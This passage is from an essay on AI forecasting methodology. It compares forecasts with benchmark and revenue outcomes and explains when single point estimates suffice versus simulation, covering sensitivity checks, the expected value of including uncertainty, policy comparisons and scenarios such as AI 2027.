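| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |

(Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publishing, so the share in that row may refer to the lower figure.)

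Altogether, about 77% of the ranges contained the result, close to the intended 80%. But there were only seven results, and the forecasters had much the same information, so this is far from 900 independent tests. The percentage also varied widely between questions.

The revenue forecasts were wrong mainly because they were centred too low. The median forecast of $16 billion was barely half the result, and a range extending by the same factor above and below it would have had to run from about $8 billion to $30 billion to include the result. About half of the error may have come from the starting figure. The survey gave revenue as $4.7 billion, based partly on data from August 2024, but the true figure at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. Applying the growth implied by the median forecast to the correct figure gives nearly $22 billion. An outdated input that all forecasters treat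 as known can therefore shift their forecasts in the same direction.

The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but nearly a quarter of the individual ranges still missed the result, so some forecasters must have been too high or too low, with ranges too narrow to allow for it. On the first three benchmarks in the table, the ranges were if anything slightly too wide.

Errors in central estimates look more serious over a longer period. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, but AI experts underestimated it too. Many critics had accused Todd of believing company hype for arguing, in a March 2025 article, that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. The article's projections for the end of 2026, which assumed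 that existing trends would continue, were also too slow.

Most groups erred in the same direction, which suggests that the centres of their forecasts were too late. If the ranges had only been too narrow, the results should have fallen on both sides of the forecasts. But these errors aren't independent, because one period of unusually fast progress affected them all. Adding a fixed correction to every future forecast would assume that progress will be unusually fast again.

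AI company leaders, the main exception, were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that treating their "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have worked fairly well. This correction turns a point estimate into a range and moves its centre later.

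## When a point estimate is enough

Giving every input a range takes time, and for some forecasts it changes neither the answer nor the decisions people base on it. Whether a single run is good enough depends on the formula, how uncertain its inputs are and what people will use the forecast for.

### Conditions for relying on a single run

If a model is close to linear over the plausible range of its inputs, running it at the mean inputs gives roughly the mean output. The forecaster has to use means, because most likely values can give a total that is far too short even when the formula only adds them up, as in the earlier four-stage scenario.

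A single run also gets the centre of the forecast nearly right when the inputs are well known, by the second-order approximation, but it doesn't give the range. If the growth rate is uncertain by 10%, a two-year wait is uncertain by about two and a half months either way.

Someone who wants only the median of effective compute can often get it by multiplying the medians of its factors. The result is exact, however wide the ranges are, if the factors are independent and the logarithm of each is symmetric around its median, because the sum of the logarithms is then symmetric too. When inputs are skewed, the median output can differ from the result of a single run with median inputs, as in the earlier example of two tasks that might each be delayed.

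Point estimates work better over short horizons because an error in a growth rate compounds. In the earlier example with a normally distributed growth rate for compute, the mean stays within 10% of the median for about a year and a half, but after five years it is 2.7 times the median. Feedback can make a point estimate unreliable sooner. *AI 2027* relied heavily on extending straight lines for the years up to 2026, but treated later years as substantially more uncertain because AI would by then be speeding up its own development.

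A single run gives the right kind of outcome if no threshold lies within the plausible range. Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency returns, 1.07, is only about a sixth of a standard deviation above the threshold of 1, so the threshold is well within the plausible range. The estimate would have to be about 2.25 to be two standard deviations above the threshold, and even then there would be a 2% chance that the true value was below it, which might be negligible for a software budget but not for a catastrophe.

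A poor forecast does no harm if every plausible result leads to the same decision. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has long used this principle to decide how thoroughly to analyse pollution risks. According to EPA's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997), a simulation may be unnecessary if a simple calculation known to overstate exposure still puts it clearly below the level of concern, or if cleaning up would be cheap. The agency recommends starting with a simple model and adding detail only when that would improve the decision. Hetes and Gallagher (2014), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment to Inform Decision Making*, similarly tell analysts to consider whether the existing assessment can distinguish between the options.

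### A check that needs no simulation

A forecaster can test most of these conditions by running the model once with every input at its middle value, then moving each input to its low and high values in turn. This takes 7 runs for three inputs, and 67 for the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Project's full model. With Kokotajlo's formula and the illustrative ranges used earlier, the waits in months are:

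| Input | Low value | Middle value | High value | Average of low and high | Gap from middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present speed-up | 26.2 | 21.2 | 16.2 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| Speed-up at automation | 15.8 | 21.2 | 26.4 | 21.1 | −0.1 |
| Doubling time | 14.9 | 21.2 | 29.7 | 22.3 | +1.1 |

If an input's low and high values are equally far from its middle value, the gap comes from curvature in the formula. The formula is linear in the doubling time, but that input still has the largest gap because its range is lopsided, running from 3.5 to 7 months around a middle value of 5. Curvature and lopsided ranges both move the mean, so the gap is worth calculating whatever causes it.

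If the low and high values are 10th and 90th percentiles and the inputs are independent, each input moves the mean by roughly 0.6 times its gap. (The squared distance at those percentiles is 1.64 times its average, and 1 ÷ 1.64 is about 0.6.) The three gaps add up to nearly 1 month, so the mean should be about 21.8 months, compared with 22.0 in the simulation.

A large gap between the middle run and the average of the low and high runs is a warning that a point estimate may not be enough. In the accelerating model with a first doubling of one year, the time to infinity is 6.7 years if each doubling takes 85% as long as the last. It is 5 years at 80% and 10 years at 90%. The average of those two is 7.5 years, 12% more than the middle run. If the high value were 100%, that run would never reach infinity, and no average could summarise the results.

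The forecaster should then check whether any run would change the decision. The Automated Coder arrives in all seven runs, before 2028 in three and later in four. Anyone whose plans depend on whether it arrives before 2028 needs probabilities.

Changing one input at a time can miss a threshold that the forecast crosses only when several inputs change together. Two more runs largely solve this, one with every input set to the end of its range that gives the earliest arrival and one with every input at the opposite end. For Kokotajlo's formula, they give 7.6 and 44.0 months. If raising an input always moves the output in the same direction, whatever the other inputs are, every combination within the ranges must fall between these two results. When both extremes lead to the same decision, so does everything in between, and the forecaster can stop there. When they don't, the decision might still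 be the same in nearly all cases, but the forecaster needs a simulation to find out.

This guarantee fails for models in which increasing an input can move the forecast in either direction. More spending on chips, for instance, might speed up AI at first and slow it later by using up investors' money. The guarantee also doesn't cover values outside the chosen ranges, so those ranges should be wide.

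### The cost of ignoring uncertainty

The best decision can differ from the one that suits the central forecast, even when that forecast is exactly right. Henrion's *Catching a plane example and EVIU* calculates when a traveller should leave home for an early flight. If every part of the journey is assumed to take its median time, the best choice is to leave 80 minutes before departure, which avoids any wait at the gate. But leaving then gives the traveller about a 50% chance of missing the plane. When the calculation includes the uncertainty, the best time to leave is around 110 minutes before departure.

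Henrion calls the benefit of the better decision the expected value of including uncertainty (EVIU). Morgan and Henrion (2012), in *The Value of Knowing How Little You Know*, a chapter of their textbook on uncertainty, connect it to Socrates' view that wisdom lies in recognising one's own ignorance. If L(a, X) is the loss from taking action a when the uncertain quantity turns out to be X, then

EVIU = E[L(a₀, X)] − E[L(a*, X)]

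where a₀ is the action that would be best if X equalled its point estimate, and a* is the action with the lowest expected loss over the whole distribution. Because a* has the lowest expected loss by definition, the EVIU is never negative. It does not subtract the cost of the analysis, so simulation is worthwhile only if the EVIU is larger than that cost.

Suppose a government wants new security rules in place when the Automated Coder arrives. If the rules are ready too early, each month costs one unit in needless restrictions. If they are ready too late, each month costs nine. Moving the target date a month later saves one unit if the Automated Coder arrives after that date, and costs nine if it arrives before. These balance when the probability of earlier arrival, F, satisfies

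9 × F = 1 × (1 − F)

so F = 0.1, and the best date to prepare for is the 10th percentile. If the 27 combinations of low, middle and high inputs are equally likely, that is about 11 months away, or July 2027. The single run's date is 21 months away, in May 2028.

| Cost of a month too late (a month too early costs 1) | Best percentile | Best date to prepare for | Expected cost at the best date | Expected cost at the single run's date | EVIU |
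|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th | 21.2 months | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 20th | 14.9 months | 10.5 | 16.5 | 6.0 |
| 9 | 10th | 11.1 months | 12.2 | 32.4 | 20.2 |

When the costs are equal, the median is the best estimate and using the single run adds nothing to the expected cost, even though the possible dates span three years. When one cost is nine times the other, using the same run makes the expected cost nearly three times the minimum. Henrion argues in the summary of a talk on RISK-ACADEMY's *Why consider uncertainty?* that the value of including uncertainty depends on the decision and its losses as well as on the amount of uncertainty.

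The 27 combinations give extreme values too much weight, but the 10th percentile in the full simulation was only a month later, at 12.2 months. The shape of the loss matters more. If the loss grew with the square of the error in either direction, the best date to prepare for would be the mean, 21.9 months, and preparing for 21.2 instead would raise the expected loss by only half a percent.

Whether a point estimate is enough also depends on the available options. If the rules take at least 22 months to write, the government should start immediately whether it uses the median or the 10th percentile. The expected value of including uncertainty (EVIU) is then zero, although the government would have gained a lot by doing the analysis a year earlier.

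The EVIU also depends on the forecaster's distribution. If the distribution puts too much probability on early dates, the calculation will show a false benefit from preparing early. A government that isn't sure of the distribution can recalculate the best date using a few alternatives.

A related measure, the expected value of partial perfect information, is the expected gain from learning the true value of one input before deciding. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) traces its use for ranking inputs to the late 1990s and notes that most later work on it has been in medicine. This measure can rank inputs very differently from shares of variance. The doubling time accounts for about half the variance in Kokotajlo's formula, but learning it has no value for a government's decision about when to start writing rules if the government has to start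 today whatever the doubling time is.

### Explaining a model and comparing policies

Single runs are good for explaining how a model works. A reader can check by hand that 4.25 doublings of 5 months each take about 21 months, then change one number and see why the answer changes. The EPA suggests using point estimates to answer questions about specific scenarios and help communicate risks, and wants analysts to report them alongside simulations where possible.

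Point estimates also work well for comparing policies that depend on the same uncertain inputs. Suppose one regulation would make every doubling take 10% longer and another 20% longer. In the single run, they delay the Automated Coder by 2.1 and 4.2 months. Across the 27 combinations, the date ranges over more than three years under either regulation, but the second always causes exactly twice as much delay as the first, so the uncertainty about the date largely cancels when the two are compared.

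More generally, if the outcomes of two policies have the same standard deviation, σ, and a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the difference between them is

σ√(2(1 − ρ))

If the forecasts for two policies each have standard deviation σ and their correlation is 0.95, the standard deviation of the difference between them is about a third of σ. The forecaster has to use the same inputs for both policies in each run so that the shared uncertainty cancels. Drawing separate inputs for each policy would make the difference look far more uncertain than it is.

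The cancellation is weaker when the policies work in different ways. One example is a regulation that makes every doubling take 15% longer, compared with a fixed three-month pause. In the single run, the regulation delays arrival by 3.2 months and the pause by 3. But the pause causes the longer delay in 12 of the 27 combinations, all with early arrival dates. In the fastest one, the regulation adds only 1.1 months. The regulation's average delay is slightly higher, so a policymaker who cares only about the average can rely on the single run. One who thinks extra time matters most when AI arrives quickly should prefer the pause.

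### Scenarios that follow one path

A scenario such as *AI 2027* can follow only one path or a few. *AI 2027* presents itself as one of many possible futures. It argues that working through a whole path in detail makes people notice questions and connections they would otherwise miss, and compares the exercise to the US military's war games about Taiwan. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people.

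They also argue that most claims about the future are too vague to check, whereas a concrete story lets people judge later who was right. Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, written in 2021, got many things wrong but correctly predicted $100 million training runs and sweeping controls on AI chip exports.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures of progress had advanced at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to about 75%. If progress continued at 65%, the takeoff that the scenario placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The original figure would have been 75% if they had averaged over individual predictions instead of categories of prediction. Progress slower than the scenario doesn't show that the forecasters' probabilities were wrong, because 2027 was only their most likely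 year.

A scenario used to test a policy needs to be plausible, but it doesn't have to be the most likely one. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends trying to write a plausible story in which a proposal makes the world better, and argues that many proposals for managing advanced AI run into difficulties at this step. A single scenario is useful here because one plausible failure is enough to expose a weakness, though a proposal that succeeds in one scenario might still fail in others.

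Testing a policy against several scenarios reduces that problem. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK's Government Office for Science, combines six major uncertainties in different ways to create five contrasting futures. The scenarios leave out any action by the UK government so that officials can test policies against them. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends the same approach as a complement to forecasting, on the grounds that neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods give reliable predictions. Such scenarios show whether a policy works in varied conditions, but without probabilities they can't show how likely it is to work.

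Some scenarios are recommendations rather than forecasts. AI Futures Project presents *AI 2040*, in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, as one of these. The right test for such a plan is whether each step is feasible. One commenter thought the scenario relied too readily on political leaders adopting the AI safety community's view by 2028, and left out the possibility of the US government taking over the AI companies.

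Readers may still mistake a scenario for a forecast. Forethought observes that many news outlets reported *AI 2027* as a sharp prediction, and it expects some people to dismiss the scenario's writers when 2027 passes without the events they described. Even a median can mislead, because most people would take "4 years" to mean three to five years. Writers can reduce the confusion by publishing their probabilities prominently beside the scenario.

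Acting on one date can also be a mistake for individuals. Forethought recommends that governments and academics put extra effort into preparing for the early arrival of transformative AI, when the world would be least ready, but warns that planning only for early arrival rules out slower projects that could do a lot of good. The essay's author once thought it was too late to write another book, which would take about five years to have an effect, but now puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book would probably still come out in time.

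### Objections to simulation

A simulation needs a range for every input and, ideally, the correlations between inputs. Most of the work is in collecting this information. Hetes and Gallagher acknowledge that probabilistic methods generally take more time, data and expertise than single estimates. They recommend a sensitivity analysis to see whether the extra work is justified.

Another objection is that simulation gives false precision. If nobody knows how uncertain a doubling time is, a range of 3.5 to 7 months is a guess, and a 28% chance calculated from it may seem more reliable than it is. EPA's *Use of Monte Carlo Simulation in Risk Assessments*, guidance from one of the agency's regional offices, warns that the tails of the results are very sensitive to the shapes of the input distributions and that information about correlations is rarely available. The office therefore advises against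 making simulation the main method of assessing risk, but still considers it clearly better than describing uncertainty only in words.

Readers may understand that a single best guess is rough but mistake a detailed probability for a measurement, even though the point estimate makes the more precise assumption, that the doubling time is exactly 5 months. Forecasters can avoid giving that impression by rounding their results and showing how much the answer changes under different reasonable ranges for the inputs.

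Opacity is a more serious problem for large models. Few readers can check a simulation with 33 uncertain parameters, and a modeller who wants a particular answer can adjust several of them slightly without anyone noticing. Hetes and Gallagher warn that people can use opaque simulations to manipulate results and hide the basis of a decision, though they add that the same can happen with single estimates. They advise particular caution with one-off decisions that nobody will revisit. Presenting the simulation together with the point estimate, as they suggest, helps because readers can work through the single run themselves and then ask which inputs account for any difference between the two.
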